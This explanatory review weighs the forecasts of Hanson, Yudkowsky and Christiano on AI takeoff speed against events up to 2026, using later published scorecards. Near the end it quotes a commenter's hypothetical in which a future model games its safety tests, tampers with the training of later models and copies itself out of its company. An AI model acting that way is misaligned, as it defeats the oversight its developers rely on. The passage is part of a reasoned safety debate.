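# Who was right about AI takeoff? The published verdicts of 2023 to 2026

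## The two views and what each said would happen

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Since 2008 a small group of researchers has argued over what that period, and the years just before it, will look like. Gradualists, including the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, expect weaker but already transformative AI to change the economy visibly before superhuman AI arrives. Proponents of the discontinuity view, chiefly the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, expect capability to jump somewhere near the human level, with little visible transformation beforehand.

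Plans for making AI safe depend on whether takeoff is gradual or sudden. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes both cases. If takeoff is gradual, people will see it coming. They can test systems slightly below human level and involve governments, and ordinary political and economic competition will shape the outcome. If it is sudden, nobody gets much warning, so researchers must have their safety methods ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system controls what happens next.

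Between 2023 and 2026, several writers published scorecards judging which side's forecasts better fit later events. The forecasts come from a 2008 blog debate, an essay Christiano published in 2018, and a long typed conversation between Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021.

### The debate of 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued, in late 2008, over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local rise in one AI's capability through self-improvement, where "fast" meant over weeks or hours and "local" meant that a single system or project would leave everyone else behind. An AI that is good at designing AI would build a better version of itself, which would then be better at designing the next version. Yudkowsky later gave the example of a mind running a million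 times faster than ours. It would do a year's thinking in about thirty-one seconds, so it would be odd to expect its next generation of computer chips to take the eighteen months that human engineers need.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had any chance. Tools that improve each other are common, he wrote, but these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

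Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was as well placed as any small group to pull far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these come from a big community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed some key idea. Among the factors that make a leader pull far ahead of its rivals, he gave weight to how easily information leaks. He thought farming and industry spread their gains more evenly than the origin of life did, mainly because rivals could copy more.

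Yudkowsky accepted most of the list and added "recursivity", the speed with which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He used recursivity, and the idea that early wins make later ones easier, to explain why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team did not.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected AI to remake the world over decades, as mechanical gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railroads. He thought the first AIs would be uploaded human brains. Yudkowsky, in the same account, expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years. That range is wider than "weeks or hours" because the answer depends on the starting point. Both men were measuring from the arrival of something like human-level AI, and neither timescale specified when that would be.

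### Christiano's essay of 2018

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) gave the gradualist side a numerical criterion. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected this to happen, and he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of roughly 2.8% a year. Doubling in eight years takes about 9% a year, in four years about 19%, and in one year 100%. Christiano forecast that world output would grow by an average of 19% a year for four years, faster than it has ever grown, before it first doubled in a single year. He described the rival view as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

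The argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, because it is easier to make. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much growth and military power. There would also be a financial incentive to build it first. If someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have paid someone else to raise half that sum, train an AI that could only transform the world, and collect the profits in between. Very powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that less powerful AI had already transformed.

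Humans are a difficult case for this argument, because chimpanzees have most of our brain but almost none of our effect on the planet. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could open up a large unused potential. He expected engineers to leave no such potential unused, because they will be pushing for usefulness at every step. Yudkowsky replied that the brain evolution shaped for chipping handaxes could also build nuclear plants, which he took as proof that some designs, once found, bring a whole range of abilities together. Whether AI developers will find such a design early or late is close to the centre of the dispute.

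The word "slow" can mislead. If superhuman AI arrives in 2040, the economy of 2038 looks fairly ordinary on the discontinuity view, but on Christiano's view it is already growing faster than it ever has. For a given arrival date, then, a slow takeoff means that AI has larger effects sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superhuman AI to come later. The word has annoyed others too, and one post is titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Christiano's criterion does not depend on when AI arrives, but it is harder to meet if AI arrives early. If the first one-year doubling fell in 2030, the four-year doubling would have to run from 2026 through 2029 at the latest.

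### The dialogue of 2021

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky posted a running commentary on Christiano's essay in a chat server. Christiano joined him that evening, and a week later they resumed with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had published her own forecast of AI timelines. They also exchanged written comments later that year. They spent much of the discussion trying to find a disagreement that would show up in events before the end of the world.

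They disagreed about economic growth. Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until a superhuman AI killed everyone, without explosive growth first. (Christiano thought recent growth was nearer 3 or 4%.) Yudkowsky thought laws and bureaucracies would keep even useful AI out of the economy. He pointed out that designing a vaccine can take a day but getting permission to sell it takes years. He thought AI might end the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car. Christiano replied that housing and medicine were the wrong places to look. He expected growth to start in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and data centres, and some countries to allow it even if others did not. He considered a year of 10% world growth before superhuman AI very likely. Yudkowsky called that "genuinely hard", but agreed that such a year, if AI had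 clearly caused it, would look like the start of what Christiano predicted.

Christiano thought that Codex, the code-writing model OpenAI had just released, might quickly reach revenue of less than $10 million a year and then double annually. After five doublings it would still be below $320 million. He put the value of machine translation at something like $100 million a year and expected it to grow about twofold annually, not tenfold. He would be "pretty surprised" if romantic chatbots passed $1 billion a year before self-driving cars passed $10 billion, whereas Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before AI was allowed to drive freely on the roads. Christiano's general rule was that income on a new scale does not come from nowhere. He would not be shocked if a firm spent $1 billion and ended up earning $1 billion a year, but he would be if it earned $100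 billion a year.

Yudkowsky made no firm prediction about Codex. He said he would have no right to feel surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. If he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as code or chatbots.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on a measure when they discussed investment. Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions. He thought Google might spend $100 billion training a single model, and that the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chip factories and data centres, would cost around $10 trillion. Yudkowsky replied that spending more than $50 billion on a particular project to build AGI (artificial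 general intelligence, an AI able to do the full range of human mental work) would start to be weak evidence for Christiano's view, and that at $10 trillion the evidence would favour Christiano by perhaps twenty to one. Christiano said that low overall growth of AI would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky, even though Yudkowsky had not predicted it, because Christiano himself was forecasting absurdly high levels quite soon.

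Christiano made one more financial forecast, that the chip designer Nvidia could not keep its large markup on graphics processors and would fall behind other companies that stood to gain from AI. This can be checked against stock prices, but it doesn't help decide between the two men because Yudkowsky had no contrary view.

Christiano forecast "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming very significantly before superhuman AI. Yudkowsky thought that Codex had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level and that its abilities would keep advancing in jumps. Christiano saw Codex as a striking demonstration that was not yet useful but got steadily better with scale. Cotra asked whether coding models would double or quadruple programmers' productivity before the end, and neither man gave a number.

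Yudkowsky and Christiano's argument about the size of jumps kept returning to Go, the board game at which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky treated the win as a plain break in the trend. Christiano replied that Go programs had gained about one handicap stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and that the first AlphaGo was not far from where a well-funded project should have been. After several corrections, he granted that the later AlphaZero was probably ten years ahead of schedule. But almost nobody had been working on Go, and he argued that such jumps happen when a field moves from lone programmers to a large laboratory and become rare once an industry is spending heavily. Yudkowsky predicted from the same history that the time between an AI's first competence at a narrow task and its passing the best humans would keep getting shorter. Christiano expected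 each such climb to take years, not decades, and mentioned medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, later the subject of a bet between them, as a possible yardstick.

They also disagreed about what GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was missing. Yudkowsky thought it had learned a vast number of shallow patterns but lacked a deep core of general intelligence, and that its successors would need at least one large change in architecture, not just more layers. Christiano did not think a core was missing, and expected the same kind of model to improve smoothly to human level with more scale and perhaps a different training objective. He listed possible changes for Yudkowsky to sort into large and small. By Yudkowsky's sorting, large changes were already happening more than once a year.

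This stemmed from their disagreement about self-improvement. Christiano expected the time an AI would need to improve itself to superhuman level without human help to roughly halve each year. An AI that needed two years would come well before one that needed two hours, so successive doublings of AI output would take a year, another year, then six months, then three. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear pile. If each neutron that splits an atom leads on average to 0.999 further splittings, the reaction dies away, but at 1.001 it grows without limit, though the two piles are almost the same. In Cotra's summary, which Christiano accepted, both men thought the time needed for self-improvement was infinite for weak systems, but Yudkowsky expected it to drop from there to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and then shrink.

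They therefore expected different kinds of builders. Christiano expected the work to be done by large firms in a crowded industry with trillions of dollars of cumulative research behind it, where nobody could get far ahead cheaply. Yudkowsky's examples were the Wright brothers, the builders of the first atomic pile, and AlphaGo's team of about fifteen people backed by a rich company, all working just outside the areas where most of the money was. He thought the decisive AI might be a strange prototype, not closely related to any system that had earned a trillion dollars, though he would not have been shocked if an AGI project were openly a gigantic enterprise.

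### The end point and the path

Christiano had offered to bet on about ten quantities, or on any that Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky mostly declined, because he claimed to know something about where AI would end up but very little about how it would get there. He compared it to a rocket, whose flight is turbulent in the lower atmosphere and easier to predict above it. He said that for the next few years both men would extrapolate the same straight trend lines from the same data, as any good forecaster would. Progress would rise above some of those lines, but in 2015 he could not have said that this would happen with Go.

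Yudkowsky used the roboticist Hans Moravec as an example of how extrapolating straight lines misleads. In 1988 Moravec estimated that ten trillion operations a second would be enough for a humanlike computer, and projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec was right about the hardware curve but wrong in everything he inferred from it about AI, because the curve left out algorithms. Christiano read the same book as pointing to human-level AI around 2030, in which case Moravec was one of the better forecasters of his day. Yudkowsky distrusted this kind of rereading, saying that after any event someone can find a measure on which progress was smooth all along.

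The Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates his point with a hypothetical AI whose intelligence, measured on something like an IQ scale, triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes everything. The curve is equally smooth in both years, but people living through the second would hardly call it gradual.

Christiano had no objection to a theory whose distinctive claims all concern the end, but he objected when Yudkowsky also said that events such as AlphaGo had taken people like Christiano by surprise. If the two would have made the same predictions until the last moment, nothing that happened before then could count for Yudkowsky or against Christiano. Betting on Yudkowsky's main prediction was also impractical, because he could collect only when the world was ending.

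Yudkowsky then proposed a looser alternative to bets. He and Christiano would each say roughly what they expected of AI over the next three years, somebody would review the predictions afterwards, and any prediction that both endorsed would count for neither. Christiano agreed that this would have much of the value of betting.

The forecasts that later reviewers assessed varied widely in precision. In the table, a forecast is testable by 2026 if figures published by then could count for or against it. It is testable only later if it refers to superhuman AI or to a scale of growth that must come before it can be tested. It is too vague if neither man said what would count as a correct prediction.

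| Forecast | Who | Number or date | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI improves itself far past all rivals in weeks or hours | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Duration, no date | Only later |
| Many contributors build up AI's effects over decades | Hanson, 2008 | Duration, no date | Only later |
| World output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | Christiano, 2018 | Numbers, no date | Only later |
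| World output grows 10% in one year before superhuman AI | Christiano, 2021 | Number, no date | Only later |
| World growth stays near 5% a year until the end | Yudkowsky, 2021 | Number, no date | Only later |
| Codex earns under $10 million a year at first, then doubles annually | Christiano, 2021 | Number and pace | By 2026 |
| Machine translation, at about $100 million a year, grows roughly twofold annually | Christiano, 2021 | Number and pace | By 2026 |
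| Self-driving cars pass $10 billion a year before romantic chatbots pass $1 billion | Christiano, 2021 | Numbers, no date | By 2026 |
| Romantic chatbots reach $1 billion a year before AI has the freedom of the roads | Yudkowsky, 2021 | Number, no date | By 2026 |
| Nvidia's markup shrinks over the coming years | Christiano, 2021 | Rough date | By 2026 |
| More than $50 billion spent on one AGI project would be weak evidence for Christiano | Yudkowsky, 2021 | Number, no date | By 2026 |
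| The whole effort to build transformative AI costs around $10 trillion | Christiano, 2021 | Number, no date | Only later |
| The decisive AI may be a prototype with no trillion-dollar forerunner | Yudkowsky, 2021 | Number, no date | Only later |
| Coding assistants improve in small steps and greatly speed up programming before superhuman AI | Christiano, 2021 | None | Too vague |
| The climb from first competence to beyond the best humans keeps getting shorter | Yudkowsky, 2021 | None | Too vague |
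| GPT-3's successors need a large change of architecture to gain real understanding | Yudkowsky, 2021 | None | Too vague |
| More scale, with small adjustments, is enough to reach human level | Christiano, 2021 | None | Too vague |

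## Verdicts that the gradualists did better

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which appeared online in 2023, is the earliest and most thorough of the published scorecards. It covers the collected debate, some 700 pages of blog posts and essays from 2008 to 2013, plus an in-person argument between the two men in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Keeping to one document made it harder to cherry-pick either man's best or worst moments, and each debater provided a baseline for the other. The reviewer skipped questions on which little evidence had emerged since the debate. For the rest, the reviewer judged who would have been more surprised by the years since, a reader who had believed Hanson or one who had believed Yudkowsky.

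None of this could test foom directly, because in 2023 no AI had come near the point where the two men's predictions diverged. The reviewer instead scored the beliefs behind their predictions. An AI might well get far ahead of its rivals in a short time if it could run on an old desktop computer and its improvements were useless to any other system, but it would have far less chance if it needed a warehouse full of processors and had much the same design as they did.

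Five of the questions seemed to the reviewer fairly easy to call, and two did not.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | The reviewer's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or a computer emulation of a scanned human brain? | Emulation, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily exchange what they have learned? | Yes, once designs converge | No | Hanson |
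| Do improvements to one AI project help the others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Does progress depend mainly on algorithms? | No, hardware and accumulated content matter more | Yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge that human civilisation has built up? | Yes | Much less than it needs the right architecture | Hard to call |
| How many insights separate AI from human level? | Thousands of small ones | About ten, perhaps one or two | Hard to call |

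Cyc was Yudkowsky's clearest win. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, wanted to give a computer common knowledge by having people enter facts by hand in a logical form that a program could reason with. The company behind it now claims 25 million axioms. Hanson admired the result and expected serious AI projects to import it, but Yudkowsky thought it almost worthless. He suggested testing a supposed AI by replacing every English name inside it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, but Cyc would be left with a little mathematics and no knowledge of the world. Modern language models do not need Cyc, and by 2011 Hanson conceded that it might have too little content or the wrong kind.

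The reviewer gave Yudkowsky only a little credit for expecting AI before brain emulation, because he and Hanson had both been very unsure about dates. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats Hanson's miss as a bigger problem that probably makes his position less relevant than it was in 2008.

Hanson did well mainly because he expected AI designs to converge. In 2008 Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine moving learned content between any two of the designs shown at conferences on general AI. He thought that even two AIs with the same design would each form their own concept on first seeing an apple, and that neither could easily use the other's. Hanson answered that almost every new technology starts out in a wide variety of forms and later settles on one, which makes sharing easier. By 2023 most AI ran on neural networks, and much of it on one type, the transformer, which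 today's language models are based on. Engineers were reusing the internal representations one network had learned for other tasks. They attached image inputs to language models, and they merged related image generators by averaging their weights, the numbers a network learns in training.

Some commenters would have given this point to Yudkowsky. One argued that developers mostly train each new system from scratch and discard the old one, which would surprise anyone who had believed Hanson. Another pointed out that averaging works only for networks that share a starting point and the early part of their training, which rules out most pairs of large language models. Commenters on the other side cited research on merging language models, and hobbyists who were improving small models with text written by GPT-4. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 about exchanging "cognitive content", and it is unclear from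 his wording whether learning from another system's output counts.

The reviewer gave Hanson the question about shared improvements for a similar reason, since a better transformer helps with speech, images and text alike. In the strongest version of his claim, Yudkowsky wrote that improvements would not spread between projects if takeoff happened in a world where every project had its own incompatible architecture. That condition did not hold. The reviewer therefore credited Hanson twice for what is close to a single correct forecast.

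The reviewer gave more weight to computing power than to Cyc. Yudkowsky had roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. The reviewer dated the modern boom from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. AlexNet's makers trained it on graphics processors, which let them build a much larger network than they otherwise could have and train it in a week. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky has since argued that researchers needed so much hardware because they could not find better methods. He may be right, but someone who believed him in 2008 would not have expected the hardware boom.

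Commenters disagreed here too. One thought that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the machine-learning papers of the following decade than from a shipment of modern chips, since they would not have known what to do with the chips. Another observed that a good language model can run on a laptop, so thinking takes little compute and only the search for the right model takes a lot. The reviewer replied that laptop-sized models were much less intelligent than the large ones and could not keep learning, whereas Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind, which presumably could. The reviewer has the better argument about what Yudkowsky claimed. The laptop argument is more relevant to what happens after someone has built a powerful AI, when low compute requirements would let its owners run many copies.

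Both hard calls involve things Yudkowsky said after the debate. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without such knowledge. The reviewer added that DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II did start from human games, and that GPT-4 learned from a large share of all human writing. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model lists eighteen authors for the section on data, more than for the section on architecture. The reviewer would give Hanson a fraction of a point if language models matter more for general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero does, but was not sure that they do.

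Yudkowsky has also claimed credit for predicting that simple systems would generalise widely. He remembered telling Hanson that people have no special brain region for designing cars but design them anyway. The reviewer searched the text for mentions of cars and cortexes and did not find the passage. The text does contain their disagreement about insights. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as an improvement on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, which sounds like Hanson's view. A commenter answered that GPT-4 was mostly GPT-3 with a lot more computing power, and that the idea behind the transformer was very simple, which sounds like Yudkowsky's view except for the part about computing power.

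The reviewer thought Hanson had probably done "a little better", though the sample was small. Someone who gave Cyc a great deal of weight could reach a tie, and with other weightings Hanson would win comfortably. The reviewer also drew a lesson about method, because Hanson's ordinary economic ideas, which had already made successful predictions elsewhere, held up better than Yudkowsky's reasoning from human evolution and the size of human skulls.

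The best objection in the comments was that the reviewer had read Hanson too charitably. Hanson liked Cyc because he believed that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, so people would first have to write the knowledge in by hand. He forecast that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, and he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Language models learned from ordinary writing without Cyc, and their abilities come largely from the kind of training he ridiculed.

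The reviewer counts this against Hanson only under the heading of Cyc, as one question out of seven. By the reviewer's own test it should count for more, because a reader who believed Hanson would have had the central development of the period backwards. A reader who believed Yudkowsky would hardly have done better, though. One commenter who thought Yudkowsky came off better in the debate still listed his dismissal of large, simple neural networks among his major mistakes. Hanson was right that AI would need enormous amounts of computing power and human-made content, but wrong about how AI systems would acquire that content.

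### The 2021 dialogue, reread

In September 2025, a commenter in an online argument about takeoff reread part of the 2021 dialogue between Yudkowsky and Christiano and posted a short verdict that Christiano looked "mildly better". Christiano had predicted larger economic effects, revenue and investment before AGI, which the commenter thought the world was on track for and to some extent already seeing. He had also predicted a smoother rise in coding ability. The commenter counted Christiano's passing forecast about Nvidia against him, and in a later edit credited Yudkowsky with winning the bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter said the comparison was hard to judge, partly because Yudkowsky had mostly not wanted to make confident predictions.

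This verdict is much less thorough than the review of the Hanson debate. The commenter did not check Christiano's figures, such as his guess about Codex's early revenue, so Christiano gets credit for expecting a lot of money to flow, but not for predicting how much. The point about investment is still fairly solid, because Yudkowsky had agreed beforehand that very large spending on one AGI project would start to count in Christiano's favor.

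The point about coding is weaker, because Yudkowsky had left room for Codex either to stagnate or to leap ahead. A forecaster who spreads his bets that widely loses only a little credit when progress turns out smooth. One measure of the loss, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities two forecasters gave to what happened. If Christiano had thought smooth progress 80% likely and Yudkowsky 40%, smooth progress would earn Christiano log₂(0.8/0.4), or one bit. Neither man gave such figures in 2021, so nobody can calculate the actual loss, and "mildly" seems about as strong a word as the evidence allows.

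The commenter hoped that other people would use language models to grade both camps' old predictions properly. A similar grading exists for a newer forecast, AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI goes from automating programmers' work to superintelligence in about a year. The scenario included numerical predictions, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checked those for the first year and found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI 2027 had predicted that AI would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by mid-2025, but progress on the test was surprisingly slow.

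That result is mild evidence against a very fast takeoff, and it concerns only the run-up. It also shows how much easier it is to score forecasters who commit to a rate. Assuming the 65% speed and slower growth in computing power and staff, the same group calculated that the takeoff it had described would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### How fast foom was supposed to be

The main objection in the September 2025 discussion was that it was too early to judge anyone. One participant argued that the best language models barely reasoned until December 2024, and that eight months later two systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. If models went from there to beyond human comprehension within a couple of years, that would still be a very short time.

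The replies were mainly about what "short" had originally meant. Yudkowsky had said "weeks or hours" and expressly excluded years. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. Another commenter, who had worked at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly remembered the claim as being that AI would go from almost incapable of intellectual work to able to overpower humanity in days, weeks or months. The former employee thought many of the predictions people around MIRI were making at the time only made sense if they believed something that strong, and wished everyone had been clearer about it.

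By that standard, some of the forecasters who now worry most about a rapid takeoff expect a much slower one. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, Eli Lifland, one of the people behind AI 2027, gave a median of two years from an automated coder (an AI that fully automates programming) to superintelligence. His 80th percentile was ten years or a bit more, and he called slower takeoffs plausible. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo has a median of about one year, according to AI Futures Project.

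Lifland counts an AI as superintelligent when, at essentially every cognitive task, its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median human. He expects some time to pass between an AI that matches the top experts and one that reaches this level, especially if AI does not rapidly improve its own software.

His median year was 2032 for the automated coder and 2036 for superintelligence, but his median for the gap between them was two years, not four. Subtracting the medians of distributions with long tails doesn't generally give the median gap. He also hedged about the dates. In the interview, he described Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, as new and said that it and Anthropic's revenue growth might bring his forecasts forward a little.

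A takeoff on Lifland's two-year timescale could refute the old idea of foom, which would take only weeks, and still count as fast by Christiano's test. If world output first doubled within a single year soon after superintelligence arrived, the four-year doubling his test requires would have to begin roughly two years before AI could automate programming.

One commenter wrote in 2026 that the older idea of a fast takeoff was the one that mattered. The commenter had been asked around 2018 or 2019 why a fast takeoff seemed implausible, and had answered that Christiano's definition of "fast" was quite different from the one in the earlier literature. The implausible part was a "seed AI" improving itself within days or months before anything remotely comparable existed. People now say that they never actually predicted this and that it was only something their model did not rule out. The commenter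 was willing to believe that, but had spent a lot of time on the writings of Yudkowsky and MIRI and was sure that deferring to Yudkowsky and MIRI, as understood at the time, would have led to bad predictions.

This verdict is easy to dispute because it covers a whole body of writing as one reader remembered it, with no list of claims. Someone replied by pointing to a chapter Yudkowsky published in 2008 on AI as a factor in global risk. In it, he openly leaves the speed of takeoff undecided and argues that people must be able to cope with the fastest plausible case. The person who replied thought Yudkowsky had stressed that case too much, but not unreasonably. On this reading, much of the foom literature was planning for a fast takeoff without predicting one. The definition from the Hanson debate is harder to read that way, since Yudkowsky introduced it there as something "we are likely to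 see". The former MIRI employee had also taken the fast case as a prediction while still working there, so any misunderstanding was not limited to outsiders.

A 2022 argument about deferring to Yudkowsky concerned a critic's list of his bad forecasts, which the critic admitted were cherry-picked. On takeoff, the critic objected to the reasoning rather than the results, arguing that high confidence in a fast takeoff was unjustified in the early 2000s because its proponents had not yet dealt with the obvious counterarguments. The critic added that a number of people changed their minds when others later set these out. A defender answered that Yudkowsky was among the best few thinkers on a very difficult subject, and that people who break new ground always have mixed records, while those who never make a big claim have no record to criticise. On this view, it makes sense to defer to him about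 which ideas deserve attention, but much less sense to defer to him about exact probabilities. This defence does not really answer the 2026 commenter's complaint, which was about predictions.

### The list of 2022 and Christiano's reply

In 2022 Yudkowsky published 43 reasons to expect the first powerful AGI to kill everyone. About a week later Christiano replied, accepting roughly half of them. In spring 2026 a reviewer with no background in alignment research went through the list and checked any point that implied something about existing models against those models. The reviewer had expected to disagree equally with Yudkowsky and his critics, but disagreed much more with Yudkowsky. The reviewer still accepted most of the list, but thought that four years of progress had fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's and that much of Yudkowsky's argument depended on vague phrases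 such as "sufficiently powerful".

Most of the list concerns whether anyone can make AI safe, but part of the disagreement is about takeoff. Yudkowsky expected many of the worst problems to appear after a sharp gain in capability. The reviewer wrote that no such gain had arrived by spring 2026, although AI companies were already using their models heavily in their own research. Each new model was somewhat better than the last, so the safety methods for GPT-3 didn't need to work on GPT-5.4. Developers only had to manage the step from GPT-5.2, and then the next one. The reviewer expected this to continue until AI systems were "running the show", because of scaling laws, the regular improvement in performance as developers add computing power and data. That forecast is an extrapolation, and the two sides have disagreed since 2008 about whether such trends hold near the human level.

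Christiano got most of his credit for describing how AI would develop in the meantime. The reviewer found that his 2022 reply matched both how companies now train their models, which is by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model when it succeeds) on huge numbers of short tasks, and the spread of AI into software engineering, where it was speeding up the work. The reviewer thought Christiano had even anticipated the idea of a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

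Christiano had also expected the first big gains in science and engineering to come from people working closely with AI systems that use tools. The reviewer contrasted this with a model that learns only from internet text and then designs nanotechnology on request in one attempt. The evidence on this point was thin, mostly leading academics' accounts of how they use AI. It fits Christiano's expectation but doesn't show that later breakthroughs will come the same way.

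The reviewer also concluded from the training on short tasks that when companies spend more on one skill, the model improves at that skill much faster than at others, so its abilities do not all arrive together. Some commenters disagreed. One argued that specialised training takes a model only a little past the general frontier, and that models that become good software engineers also become good lawyers. Another said that o1 and o3, OpenAI's first models to reason at length before answering, had made AGI seem slightly further off because the new training had generalised so little. This matters for takeoff because a lab might see a jump if training a model on programming also made it a general scientist. The reviewer thought the companies must have measured how much of the gain carries over to other skills, but nobody in the discussion had their figures.

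The reviewer's sharpest remark was about Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to a rocket. The reviewer wrote that some of the people Yudkowsky argues with had predicted the path pretty precisely, so a bystander might start to wonder whether they understood rockets better than he did. An early draft said he was "surrounded" by such people. A commenter objected that it was basically just Christiano, and that the gap between the two men was not huge. Christiano had lost the olympiad bet and had reportedly lowered his probability of a slow takeoff, by his own definition, to 40%. Someone else disputed that it was just Christiano, having agreed with his predictions when he made them and knowing others who did. The first commenter conceded this but still thought that nobody had predicted the path precisely, though Christiano had come closer than Yudkowsky. The reviewer toned down the sentence.

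Another respondent doubted that the lack of a sharp gain meant much yet. They argued that a sudden acceleration from AI doing AI research was not yet due, because models had only begun to work for long stretches without going in circles and human researchers were still the bottleneck.

In the most interesting reply, a commenter accepted that AI capability might keep rising smoothly but denied that this was reassuring. Suppose an AI starts 50 points below the level at which it could defeat its developers' safeguards, and gains one point a month. The danger after *t* months is then max(0, *t* − 50), which stays at zero for more than four years and starts to climb in month 51, even though the AI improves no faster that month than before. Under this model, both sides should expect a smooth record up to 2026. In the commenter's scenario, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 pass their safety checks and GPT-6 seems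 probably fine. GPT-6.2 is no bigger a step than the others, but it cheats on its tests until the company puts it to work internally, tampers with the training of every later model, and copies itself outside the company.

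## Verdicts for sudden change, or for no result yet

Yudkowsky judged his debate with Hanson in 2021, before the 2023 reviewer did. In the written exchange that accompanied his dialogue with Christiano, he claimed to have come off better than Hanson "compared to the way that history went". He credited two other people with bold predictions that came true. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, expected deep learning to work and expected to master Go with it. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, expected networks to keep improving as they grew, and that expectation led to GPT-2 and GPT-3.

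Yudkowsky's main evidence was that AlphaGo and AlphaZero seemed to surprise people with Hanson's outlook, even if they found smooth trends afterwards. Christiano replied that this objection to hindsight should lead to predictions. If some measure usually turns out to have followed a smooth trend, a gradualist should give any particular trend a better chance of staying smooth than Yudkowsky would. Christiano expected Yudkowsky to predict too many broken trends, underestimate how much spending on AI would grow, overrate DeepMind's lead, and expect AGI too soon. Spending did grow enormously and DeepMind's rivals caught up, but Yudkowsky had given no figures that these events could contradict. Christiano's criticism of Yudkowsky's AGI dates looks weaker now, since many forecasters have moved their own dates closer.

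Another participant objected that Yudkowsky's claim was not a forecasting record, because he had too much freedom to choose which events counted, and asked for scores based on stated probabilities. Someone replied that the objector had happily shared an equally informal list of Yudkowsky's bad forecasts. The complaint about informality was fair, and it applies to every verdict on the 2008 debate, since neither man attached probabilities to most of what he said. The 2023 reviewer at least worked through one document and counted points for both men, whereas Yudkowsky judged his own case, mostly on one run of events that he already thought favoured him.

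In the 2022 argument about deferring to Yudkowsky, one commenter was amazed that anyone could think a decade of deep learning strongly vindicated Hanson, and said it fitted views like Yudkowsky's better. The commenter also defended LOGI, an early AI design of Yudkowsky's that looks nothing like a modern language model. Yudkowsky had never said that neural networks couldn't work, the commenter wrote, so their success did not prove him wrong. The commenter added that far more people now took the danger from AI seriously than when Yudkowsky had been almost alone in warning about it.

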